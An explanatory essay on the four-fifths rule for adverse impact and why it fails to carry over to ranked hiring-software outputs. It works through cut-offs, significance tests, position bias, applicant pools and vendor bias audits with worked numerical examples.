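# The four-fifths rule and ranked candidate lists: cut-offs, representation constraints and why no standard has been agreed

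## What the four-fifths rule measures

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, compares the rates at which an employer selects applicants from different groups. A large enough gap between those rates counts as a sign that a hiring step, such as a test or an interview, may be holding one group back. Applying the rule requires knowing which applicants got through the step, and much hiring software doesn't settle that. It ranks applicants by score, and a recruiter reads down the list until the places are filled. The selection rates can't be calculated until someone decides where on the list to stop.

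### Selection rates and the impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the number of its applicants whom the employer selects at a given step, divided by the number who reached that step. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of whichever group does best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

*Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) gives the example of an employer that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or 0.74. Because this is below 0.8, it counts under the rule as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group under a procedure that is neutral on its face. To reach 0.8, the employer would have had to select 72% of the Black applicants.

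Whether a hiring process passes the four-fifths rule depends a good deal on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare a process that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, while the second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. But with 1,000 applicants from each group, the first would hire five fewer Black applicants than white applicants, and the second would hire 170 fewer. Raghavan and Kim reasonably doubt that the gap of five is necessarily more serious.

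Counting rejections reverses the result. The process that passes the rule rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, so Black applicants are rejected nearly three times as often. The process that fails rejects 98.5% and 98%, which is almost no difference. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that swapping the favorable outcome for the unfavorable one produces a different measure from the same facts.

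### Where the rule came from

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It plainly barred hiring tests meant to keep Black workers out, but it left employers unsure about tests that had the same effect unintentionally. The Supreme Court took up such a case in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high school education or a passing mark on a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither had much to do with performing the job well. The Court held that they could violate Title VII even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact. Disparate treatment is the claim that an employer treated someone differently because of race, sex or another protected trait.

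Several federal agencies shared enforcement and had written differing guidelines on tests. In 1978 four of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Department of Labor, the Department of Justice and the Civil Service Commission, agreed on a single text, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

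Under the Guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Validating a test means producing evidence that it predicts or measures job performance, for instance by showing that people with higher scores later do better work. Such studies are technical and expensive, and the agencies did not ask for one where a procedure had no adverse impact. They therefore used the four-fifths rule as a quick way to tell which procedures deserved a closer look. Raghavan and Kim recount that the agencies described it from the start as a rule of thumb for spotting "serious discrepancies" in hiring and promotion, and said it was not meant for resolving individual complaints.

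Under section 4D of the Guidelines (EEOC, 1978), the agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but there are exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has brought in an atypical pool of minority or female candidates. Where the figures suggest adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider data from a longer period or from use of the same procedure elsewhere.

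Enforcement agencies also usually begin with the hiring process as a whole. If the final outcome shows no adverse impact, they usually do not examine the separate steps, which may include a software screen.

Despite these qualifications, employers had a strong reason to stay above 0.8, since falling below it could mean paying for a validation study and answering an agency's questions. Vendors of hiring software now cite the same figure for their products.

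### The three steps of a disparate impact case

In court the ratio has a smaller part than its fame suggests. A disparate impact case under Title VII runs as follows.

1. The applicant who sues must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact, usually by means of statistics. Lawyers call this the prima facie case.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
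3. If the employer manages that, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Raghavan and Kim note that very few cases succeed this way.

The impact ratio bears only on step 1. A low ratio does not establish that the employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to justify the procedure at step 2. An employer who chose people at random would, given enough applicants, have a ratio close to 1 without learning who could do the work, so a high ratio does not show that a procedure is good. Selection rates do not show whether a procedure measures what the job requires, which Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, describes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as the one question under the Civil Rights Act about any screening device, old or new.

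What each side must prove has changed. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice behind a disparity and to bear the burden of persuasion on the employer's business justification. In 1991, Congress shifted that burden to the employer but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice.

The Justice Department now wants a much narrower reading of disparate-impact liability. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an Office of Legal Counsel opinion addressed to the EEOC, argues that liability should reach only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under this reading, aptitude tests and similar procedures are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The plaintiff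 would have to prove both that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists.

*Griggs* is an awkward precedent for this view because the company there was found to have had no discriminatory intent. The DOJ opinion replies that the facts still showed a serious risk of such intent, because Duke Power segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be a fair description of Duke Power, but the Court said expressly that a lack of discriminatory intent did not redeem such requirements. In any event, National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the DOJ opinion does not amend the statute or abolish claims by private plaintiffs or under state law.

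Even at step 1, courts have generally declined to treat four-fifths as the test. The Supreme Court said in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that the rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts, and federal appeals courts have agreed. Some plaintiffs with a ratio below 0.8 have established a prima facie case, but others have failed, particularly where the samples were small. A ratio above 0.8 does not automatically clear an employer.

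Watkins and colleagues blame their own field, computer science, for much of the confusion. Researchers took the ratio from the Guidelines, named it "disparate impact" and built it into software toolkits for checking fairness, as though it were the legal finding. The definition that Watkins and colleagues criticize also always uses the majority group's selection rate as the divisor, whereas under the Guidelines the divisor is the highest rate of any group. Suppose an employer selects 50% of the majority and 70% of a minority. Under the Guidelines, the majority's ratio is 0.71, which is evidence of adverse impact against the majority. Under the computer scientists' definition, the ratio is 1.4, which is above the four-fifths threshold and so isn't flagged.

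### Statistical significance

Courts mainly want statistics to give them some assurance that a gap in selection rates did not arise by chance. The impact ratio cannot do this, as Raghavan and Kim show with two imaginary firms. Firm 1 hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. Firm 2 hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both firms have selection rates of 30% for men and 20% for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67. But if Firm 2 had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would still have been 0.67, with men now selected at the lower rate. The ratio is poor evidence of how a firm treats either group when changing a single hire can reverse the result.

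Tests of statistical significance address this by starting from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the practice favors neither group. They then give the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Statisticians call the gap significant if that probability is below a chosen threshold, usually 10%, 5% or 1%.

Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways of filling the places, is a common choice for small numbers. Firm 2 filled five places from ten men and ten women. If it had drawn five names at random, women would have received two or fewer of the places exactly half the time, so its record is no evidence of bias.

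For larger pools courts have used the chi-squared test, and a close relative, the z-test, is easier to follow. It divides the gap between the two selection rates by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), the Labor Department's office for federal contractors, set out its thresholds in guidance last updated in 2019. OFCCP uses the z-test for pools of 30 or more people and treats a value of 2.0 or above, in either direction, as significant. For smaller pools it uses Fisher's test and treats a probability below 0.025 as significant. OFCCP treats a ratio under 0.8 as only an initial indicator and would generally not pursue a case without statistical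 and practical significance as well.

Even Firm 1 passes by that standard, because its gap of ten percentage points gives a z of 1.63. The following results keep the two selection rates fixed and change only the number of applicants.

| Men and women applying | Men and women hired | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 3 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 100 and 100 | 30 and 20 | 0.67 | 1.63 |
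| 150 and 150 | 45 and 30 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 300 and 200 | 0.67 | 5.16 |

The table also shows the weakness of significance tests. With enough applicants, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, even one too small to matter, while a biased practice can go undetected when there are few applicants. Courts therefore also consider the size of the gap. Some ask whether it has practical significance, and they sometimes use the four-fifths ratio as one measure of that.

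Even with a better formula, an analyst must still judge whom to count. Watkins and colleagues give the example of firefighters hired to serve Brooklyn. An analyst could compare them with the population of Brooklyn or of New York City as a whole, and plaintiffs have lost cases because they chose too broad a population. The chi-squared test and Fisher's test also occasionally disagree, and a judge must then decide between them on the facts.

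### Scores, rankings and labels

All of these tests use counts of how many people from each group the employer selected and how many it did not. Hiring software usually starts with a score on a continuous scale instead. A developer trains a model on past records, and the model's score for each new applicant estimates an outcome the employer cares about, such as the chance that the person will still be in the job after two years.

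Sorting applicants by score produces a ranking, which shows their order but not the gaps between their scores. The first and second applicants may be almost level or far apart. A pass/fail label contains even less information. Someone chooses a cut-off, the score or rank above which a candidate counts as selected, and the software gives everyone above it the same label, such as "recommended", whether they are just over the cut-off or at the top of the ranking.

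Recruiters use these outputs in different ways. Some interview everyone above the cut-off, so the label determines who gets an interview. Others start at the top of the ranking and interview down the list until they make an offer. Others see the score next to the résumé and weigh it with everything else, without a fixed cut-off.

Other tools give no score. Résumé parsers extract a candidate's skills, and newer systems write a prose description of the candidate. Some products search a platform's stored profiles and show the recruiter the ten best matches for a job. Nobody has applied in that case, so it is unclear even whom to count in the denominator of a selection rate.

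An invented case shows how much can turn on the form of the output. Ten men (M) and ten women (W) apply for a job, and the software ranks them, best first:

M M M M W W M W W W M W M W M W M W M W

If the vendor labels the top ten "recommended", five men and five women receive the label. If a recruiter instead gets the list without labels and has time to interview only the top four, all four will be men.

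## Why the rule does not carry over to a ranking

The four-fifths rule requires only a record of who applied and a yes or no for each person, so it suits some hiring software well. The vendor Pymetrics used games to measure traits such as focus and generosity, and its algorithms then sorted applicants into "recommend" and "do not recommend". Researchers who had both the applicant record and these recommendations applied the rule and reported bias against Black and Asian applicants (Stanford University, 2026).

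The four-fifths rule compares the rates at which groups are selected, but a ranking orders candidates without selecting or rejecting any of them. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a review of what 18 vendors of hiring assessments disclose about their products, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues wrote that there is "no clear analog of the 4/5 rule for ranking". Computer scientists had already proposed several substitutes, and LinkedIn had adopted something similar for its search results, but none had "any sort of consensus or official endorsement". Five years later, Raghavan and Kim similarly argued that tests comparing selection rates do not extend naturally beyond yes-or-no decisions.

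### The ratio depends on the cut-off

An auditor can get around the missing yes or no by choosing a cut-off. The trouble is that different cut-offs give different answers. Here again is the invented list of ten men and ten women, best first:

M M M M W W M W W W M W M W M W M W M W

The table gives the women's impact ratio at seven cut-offs. The last two columns give what the ratio would be if one man above the cut-off swapped places with a woman below it, and if one woman above it swapped places with a man below it.

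| Cut-off | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio | With one more woman, one fewer man | With one more man, one fewer woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | not possible |
| Top 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Top 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Top 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Top 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Top 9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
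| Top 10 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The list fails at every cut-off from one to eight and passes from nine to twenty. An employer with time for eight interviews and another with time for nine would reach opposite conclusions about the same software. Some official rules use a cut-off at the median, which falls just after rank ten, where the list looks perfectly balanced.

Every ranking that contains both men and women fails the four-fifths rule at at least one cut-off and passes it at another. If the employer selects only the first candidate, every group but that candidate's has a selection rate of zero. When the cut-off is at the bottom of the list, everybody is selected and all the ratios are 1.0. An auditor therefore cannot require a ranking to pass at every cut-off, because no ranking of both men and women can do so.

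The ratio is also very sensitive to small changes in the ranking. If the woman at rank ten and the man at rank eleven have almost the same score, a small change to the software could reverse them, and the women's ratio at a cut-off of ten would drop from 1.0 to 0.67. If a woman instead replaced a man in the top ten, the women's ratio would stay at 1.0 and the men's would drop to 0.67. Even the worst result in the table is weak evidence by the usual statistical standards. Four names drawn at random from the twenty would all be men about 4.3% of the time, which is above the 2.5% threshold that the Labor Department's contracting office set for small pools.

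A longer list makes the ratio steadier at any one cut-off, but the ratio can still differ from one cut-off to another. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that recruiters use to find candidates among LinkedIn's members. They collected rankings of around 26,000 candidates from 78 queries and inferred each person's gender, mostly from first names. For queries modeled on real job postings, they could retrieve all or nearly all of the list. In nearly all of these queries, women made up a smaller share of the top 25 than of the whole list, but the difference almost vanished after about rank 75.

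LinkedIn shows 25 candidates to a page. A recruiter who read only the first page would have seen too few women, but an auditor who set the cut-off at 100 would report that men and women did about equally well. The gap narrows partly because the top 100 of a list of 111 people can hardly differ much from the whole list, but that doesn't explain why the gap at the top nearly always went in the same direction.

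### Selective employers get lower ratios

Moving the cut-off changes the ratio even when the list is so long that individual swaps no longer matter. Suppose the scores of two large groups, A and B, both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. This difference is modest, since a randomly chosen member of B would outscore a randomly chosen member of A 44% of the time.

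Let c be the cut-off, measured in standard deviations above A's average, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Since B's average is 0.2 lower, a member of B has to be c + 0.2 standard deviations above B's own average to reach the same cut-off. So:

selection rate of A = 1 − Φ(c)

selection rate of B = 1 − Φ(c + 0.2)

impact ratio of B = [1 − Φ(c + 0.2)] ÷ [1 − Φ(c)]

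To select half of A, the employer puts the cut-off at A's average, where c is 0. Φ(0.2) is 0.579, so 42.1% of B pass and the ratio is 0.84. To select a tenth of A, the employer sets c at 1.28. That cut-off is 1.48 standard deviations above B's average, so only 6.9% of B pass and the ratio is 0.69. The last column below gives the z-test for a pool with 1,000 people from each group.

| Share of A selected | Cut-off c | Share of B selected | Impact ratio of B | z |
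|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.28 | 86.03% | 0.96 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 42.07% | 0.84 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 6.92% | 0.69 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 2.05 | 1.21% | 0.61 | 1.4 |

Each candidate keeps the same score in every row, but the software passes the four-fifths rule if the employer selects more than about 36% of group A and fails if the employer selects less.

This happens because members of B become scarcer relative to A as scores rise. If the groups are equal in size, then for each member of A with a score of x there are e^(−0.2x − 0.02) members of B with that score. This ratio is 0.98 at A's average, 0.76 at the 10% cut-off and 0.65 at the 2% cut-off, and it keeps falling toward zero as scores rise further. Under this model, any difference in averages, however small, will produce a selection ratio below 0.8 if the employer is selective enough.

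A significance test gives different results from the four-fifths rule, but they still depend on the cut-off, even when the scores are the same. In the top row, where the employer selects 90%, the ratio of 0.96 passes the four-fifths rule, but the z of 2.7 is above the usual threshold of 2.0. In the bottom row, where the employer selects 2%, the ratio is well below 0.8, but the gap isn't statistically significant.

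The same model assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal spread. Under that assumption, Raghavan and Kim's hiring process that fails the rule, with selection rates of 2% and 1.5%, has a difference in average score of 0.12 standard deviations. Their process that passes, with rates of 90% and 73%, has a difference of 0.67, nearly six times as large.

Real scores need not follow such neat curves, and the ratio can also move the other way. If B's average were still 0.2 lower but its scores were 20% more spread out than A's, an employer selecting 50% of A would select 43% of B. An employer selecting 2% of A would select 3% of B, because the extra spread matters more than the lower average at the top of the list. Which group the same ranking put at a disadvantage would then depend on how many candidates the employer selected.

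Employers who use rankings tend to select a small share of applicants. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) note in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* that a corporate job posting often attracts more than 200 applications. A recruiter who interviews six of 200 applicants selects 3% of them, and at that rate a small difference between groups' average scores can easily produce a ratio of selection rates below 0.8.

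### Order matters among the people selected

Even if everyone agreed on a cut-off, the impact ratio would depend only on how many people from each group were above it. In the twenty-candidate list, the top ten has five men and five women. There are 252 ways to arrange five Ms and five Ws, and all of them have a ratio of 1.0, including the one with all the men first.

This may not matter to an employer who interviews all ten before deciding. It matters a great deal to one who interviews down the list and stops at the first person worth hiring. Suppose that each candidate, man or woman, has a one-in-four chance of impressing the interviewer. The person at rank r gets the job only if everyone higher up has failed to impress, so the chance of that person getting it is:

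0.25 × 0.75^(r − 1)

The chance of getting the job is 25% for the first candidate, about 8% for the fifth and 2% for the tenth. Added up by group, these chances come to 72.8% for the five men and 21.6% for the five women. In the remaining 5.6% of cases, nobody in the top ten gets the job. The women's impact ratio for getting the job is 0.30, although the top ten is balanced and the interviewer treats everyone alike.

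An employer could count hires instead of examining the ranking, and enforcement agencies usually start from the final outcome. Across a hundred openings like this one, the employer would hire about 73 men and 22 women from equal numbers of applicants, which is an obvious gap. But a single opening produces one hire and no useful ratio, so it would take many openings to see the pattern. A vendor that tests its software before selling it has no hires to count. Hiring figures also combine the effect of the ranking with any preferences the recruiters have, while a plaintiff generally has to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity.

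Recruiters sometimes stop partway through a list of candidates. In *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023) drew on work with the human resources department of a large European company, whose screeners used the hiring platform Taleo. Some screeners searched the whole list and others only part of it. They aimed to spend one minute on each person and mainly looked for people who met a set of basic requirements. Screeners could sort the list by fields such as last name, so the order was not always a ranking by merit.

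When a recruiter stops reading after finding enough suitable people, the cut-off is wherever they stop, so nobody can know it in advance. If all twenty people on the invented list meet the requirements and the recruiter needs four, they stop at rank four, having chosen four men and read no applications from women.

Alvarez and colleagues simulated this kind of search with 120 candidates and six places. A screener who stopped early could miss the best person when the order had nothing to do with quality and good candidates were plentiful. Stopping early led to the same choices as reading the whole list when the order matched quality exactly. An employer who trusts the ranking therefore has little reason to read on, which is reasonable if the ranking does match quality.

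They also simulated a screener who gets tired. In one version, the typical error in judging a candidate grows with every application read, reaching about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 by the sixtieth. This screener still filled half the places from the protected group, as required, but assessed equally good people differently depending on where they came in the list. They assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it, and also assumed that position in the list was unrelated to group. In a ranking where women tend to come lower, the screener would be more tired, on average, when assessing women.

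Raghavan and colleagues warn that a low score could unfairly prejudice the people who assess a candidate later. If so, pass rates at the first screen would be a poor guide to who gets hired. They do not measure this effect. The closest evidence is a college admissions study, cited by Alvarez and colleagues, in which the same applicant did better after weaker applicants than after stronger ones. In a list sorted best first, everyone except the person at the top comes after people with higher scores.

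### How attention falls with rank

It is hard to measure the effect of position because the people at the top of a ranking may really be better. One solution is to shuffle the list. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) put some lists of recommendations in random order and compared how often users clicked on each rank. They did this in Sowiport, a digital library, and JabRef, a reference manager. The top item drew 53% more clicks in Sowiport, and 87% more in JabRef, than it would have if position had no influence. Recruiters have much stronger reasons to look further down a list than these users, who lose nothing by clicking on a recommended article.

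In an experiment closer to hiring, Fabris and colleagues asked 142 people from an online work platform to shortlist one or three candidates from lists of ten or twenty, for jobs such as driver and front-end developer. If rank and suitability made no difference, half the choices would come from the bottom half of the list. Only 18% did for jobs where the candidates varied widely in suitability, and 31% where they were more alike.

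Position bias explains only part of the 18%, because the lists partly followed suitability and participants had good reason to favor the top. The 31% is stronger evidence of position bias because the candidates were more evenly matched, yet the lower half still got well under half of the places.

Participants also chose from the bottom half more often when the page displayed full profiles (27% of the time) than when they had to click to open them (22%). Longer lists and shorter shortlists each seemed to reduce the bottom half's share from 26% to 23%, although these differences fell just short of significance at the 5% level. Telling participants that an AI had picked the candidates had no significant effect.

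The experiment also shows that the order of a list can affect groups differently. Half the candidates were European and half were not, and Fabris and colleagues designed the two sets of profiles to be equally suitable. Every candidate appeared on the list, so a four-fifths test of who made it onto the list would give a ratio of 1.0. But the two groups were shortlisted at different rates. Fabris and colleagues report each gap as a fraction of the higher group's rate, so subtracting it from one gives an impact ratio. With candidates in order of suitability, the ratio for non-Europeans was about 0.88. When the researchers moved Europeans up the list, it fell to 0.78, and in the tasks with the strongest position bias it was 0.59.

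These participants were not professional recruiters, and none saw a list of more than twenty. Fabris and colleagues cite earlier research in which recruiters looked further down ranked lists than ordinary web users did. Attention may therefore fall more slowly over a list of several hundred than web-search habits suggest, or start to fall later. This uncertainty also affects any measure of exposure that weights each rank by the attention it is likely to receive.

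### The missing applicant pool

So far the list has contained people who applied, but *The Discriminatory Potential of Modern Recruitment Trends*, an interview study from Germany, describes a shift toward contacting suitable people directly, whether or not they are looking for a job, because advertisements attract too few applicants. Recruiters often start with their own professional networks, especially for executive posts.

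Software makes the same kind of search across millions of profiles, and an analyst has to choose a pool to stand in for the missing applicants. Raghavan and Kim suggest that this pool could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the same industry, or everyone with suitable qualifications.

Suppose the software recommends six men and four women. The platform has 10,000 members, half of them women. Of these members, 700 men and 300 women have the right qualifications.

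| Pool | Men recommended | Women recommended | Men's rate | Women's rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 6 of 5,000 | 4 of 5,000 | 0.12% | 0.08% | Women's impact ratio is 0.67 |
| Qualified members | 6 of 700 | 4 of 300 | 0.86% | 1.33% | Men's impact ratio is 0.64 |

The same ten names are evidence of adverse impact against women if the pool is everyone on the platform, and against men if it is everyone with the qualifications. The arithmetic is simple. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives:

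(women recommended ÷ men recommended) × (men in the pool ÷ women in the pool)

The software determines only the first fraction. The second depends entirely on how the analyst defines the pool, so a vendor who is free to set the definition can choose one under which the software passes. With ten recommendations, one more or one fewer woman would also change the result a good deal. Collecting more searches would reduce that problem, but it wouldn't settle which pool is right.

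There is a reasonable case for counting only qualified people. Comparing the results of a search for pediatric nurses with all of a platform's members would attribute to the software differences that come from who trains as a nurse. But someone must decide who is qualified, and on a search platform the software often does this itself.

Behzad and colleagues, drawing on LinkedIn's published accounts, describe its system as having two stages. A search engine first retrieves profiles that match the query on criteria such as job titles, skills and employment history. A model then ranks those profiles by a score that combines how qualified each person seems and how likely they are to respond. LinkedIn's published fairness measure uses the retrieved profiles as its pool. If the search engine misses qualified women, they are missing from both the pool and the results, so the measure can give a perfect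 score even though they were excluded.

Even wording could have this effect. In the experiment by Fabris and colleagues, the profiles of recent migrants used less common terms for the same kinds of work and education, such as "line operator" for a factory operative. Raters who could not see names, employers or schools still gave these profiles an average of 3.04 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for longer-term residents of non-European descent. Human raters can work out that two job titles mean the same thing, but a search engine that matches words more literally might not retrieve the profile at all.

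The pool can depend on who is searching. Behzad and colleagues used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of LinkedIn's product, which gives usable results only for people within three steps of the account holder in LinkedIn's network. They estimated that about 4.5 million people were within reach. Another recruiter typing the same query would have different connections, and so a different denominator.

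## How vendors apply the rule by choosing a cut-off

Vendors of hiring software often choose a cut-off themselves and calculate the impact ratio at that cut-off. Some do this before any employer uses the product, and if the ratio is too low, they change the model and test it again.

### Building, testing and removing features

In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of the 18 vendors they were studying for statements about bias. Fifteen mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact in relation to their own assessments. Three of those seven (HireVue, PredictiveHire and Pymetrics) named the four-fifths rule. Some vendors may have tested more than they advertised.

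HireVue and Pymetrics gave the most detail about their methods. The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The vendor trains a model, often on data about the client's own employees.
2. It scores a test sample of people whose sex and race it knows.
3. It picks a cut-off and counts everyone above it as selected.
4. It calculates each group's impact ratio and may also test whether the gap is statistically significant.
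5. If a ratio is too low, it looks for features (the pieces of information the model uses) that go closely with sex or race. It removes these or gives them less weight.
6. It rebuilds the model and returns to step 2.

The vendor uses group data during development, which raises legal questions of its own, but the finished model scores applicants without it.

A simple example shows what step 5 can do. Suppose a score adds up two features, memory and speed. Each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and within each sex the two are unrelated. Men and women have the same average memory, but women's average speed is 0.4 lower. If w is the weight on speed, then:

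score = memory + w × speed

gap between men's and women's average scores, in standard deviations = 0.4w ÷ √(1 + w²)

The last column of the table shows how closely the new scores follow the original ones among people of the same sex.

| Weight on speed | Women's ratio if half of men pass | Women's ratio if 5% of men pass | Correlation with original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
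| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Halving the weight raises the ratio above 0.8 and barely changes the order of candidates. This is consistent with the claim by HireVue and Pymetrics that the repair reduces accuracy only slightly. But the repaired model passes only at the cut-off where the vendor tested it. An employer who takes the top 5% would still see a ratio of 0.68.

Real features rarely divide so neatly into those that differ by group and those that don't. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tried a related repair on two public datasets, one about income and the other about criminal reoffending. The repair corrected the decisions that protected traits or their close substitutes had changed. It raised the impact ratio substantially, but not to parity. The features Barach treated as legitimate qualifications also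 varied with group membership.

Vendors have a legal reason to do this, besides sparing their clients a validation study. Raghavan and colleagues point out that when a model has many features, it is easy to search for a version with a smaller gap between groups. A plaintiff could then argue that the employer should have adopted that version, so a vendor that doesn't look for one may be exposing its clients to liability.

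Pymetrics released its testing code in 2018. According to the code's documentation, *audit AI*, the user runs a model on people whose groups are known. The software then compares the groups with the highest and lowest pass rates and reports whether the difference is statistically or practically significant. The company's lead data scientist said in VentureBeat's *Pymetrics open-sources Audit AI, an algorithm bias detection tool* that the software could handle "the output of virtually any machine learning technique". If the output is a ranking, though, the user has to supply the pass mark.

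### How match scores become selections

Vendors' published audits often put the cut-off at the median score, which New York City prescribes for tools that score candidates. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) covers a match score of zero to five stars, in half-star steps. The auditor counted everyone at or above the median as selected. 62.8% of women and 60.5% of men passed, giving men a ratio of 0.96. The lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.94, for Asian candidates. The lowest for any combination of race and sex was 0.88, for Asian women and white men.

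Half-star steps produce so many ties that more than 60% of candidates could score at or above the median. An auditor can instead exclude candidates tied at the median. In an audit, posted by Swiss Re, of another product, Phenom's Fit Score, candidates had to score above the median for the particular job.

The result can depend on how ties are handled. Suppose the software gives the twenty-candidate list five stars for ranks 1 to 4, four and a half for ranks 5 to 8, four for ranks 9 to 14, and fewer for the rest. The median is four stars. If everyone at or above the median passes, that includes seven men and seven women, and the women's ratio is 1.0. If only those above the median pass, that leaves five men and three women, and the ratio is 0.6.

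Recruiters may not be using either cut-off. In Gem's AI Ranking, a language model scores each résumé from 0 to 100%, and recruiters see a ranked list of candidates, but BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2024) tests the tool using the median score as the cut-off. Eightfold tells candidates that reviewers can look at people in any order and act regardless of the model's output. If recruiters work this way, the median doesn't determine who passes, and the ratio describes the scores rather than any decision.

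Grades raise the same problem, and auditors also have to choose which jobs to include. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports no evidence of disparate impact in the grades that its Spotlight tool gives applicants. The analysis covers applications in the New York area from September 2025 to February 2026, but only for the five job profiles with the most applicants. This restriction avoids unreliable ratios from small samples but leaves jobs with fewer applicants untested.

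### Position by position at Pymetrics

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about a vendor's cut-off in real use. It uses Pymetrics's records of 4,197,168 applications, which 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

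For each position, Pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job, with random profiles from its database for contrast. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Bommasani and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as "recommend" and the rest as "do not recommend", as Pymetrics advised and had done in its own published results. On average, 58.2% of a position's applicants scored above 0.5.

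With all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives 0.90. The study's own aggregate ratio for Black applicants is 0.839, apparently because it averages across positions. Both figures are above the 0.8 threshold, and Pymetrics's researchers had also found no problem in the aggregate.

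The Guidelines apply to each job separately. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its totals across all jobs could still look balanced. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-statistic was at least 1.96.

Anyone who runs hundreds of such tests will get some significant results by chance, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep false alarms to at most 5% of the positions flagged.

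| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications going to the positions that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

In the positions that remained after correction, recommending every group at the rate of the most successful one would have advanced another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, with 17 positions showing it against women and one against men.

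Pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model before using it. In a study the company funded, outside researchers had also confirmed that seven of its models had to meet an adverse-impact limit during training. The later results suggest that passing on a test sample does little to guarantee that a model will pass for the people who apply for a given job. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that they had no causal evidence for why the gaps arose. Bana guessed that the games pick up behavior that acts as a proxy for race.

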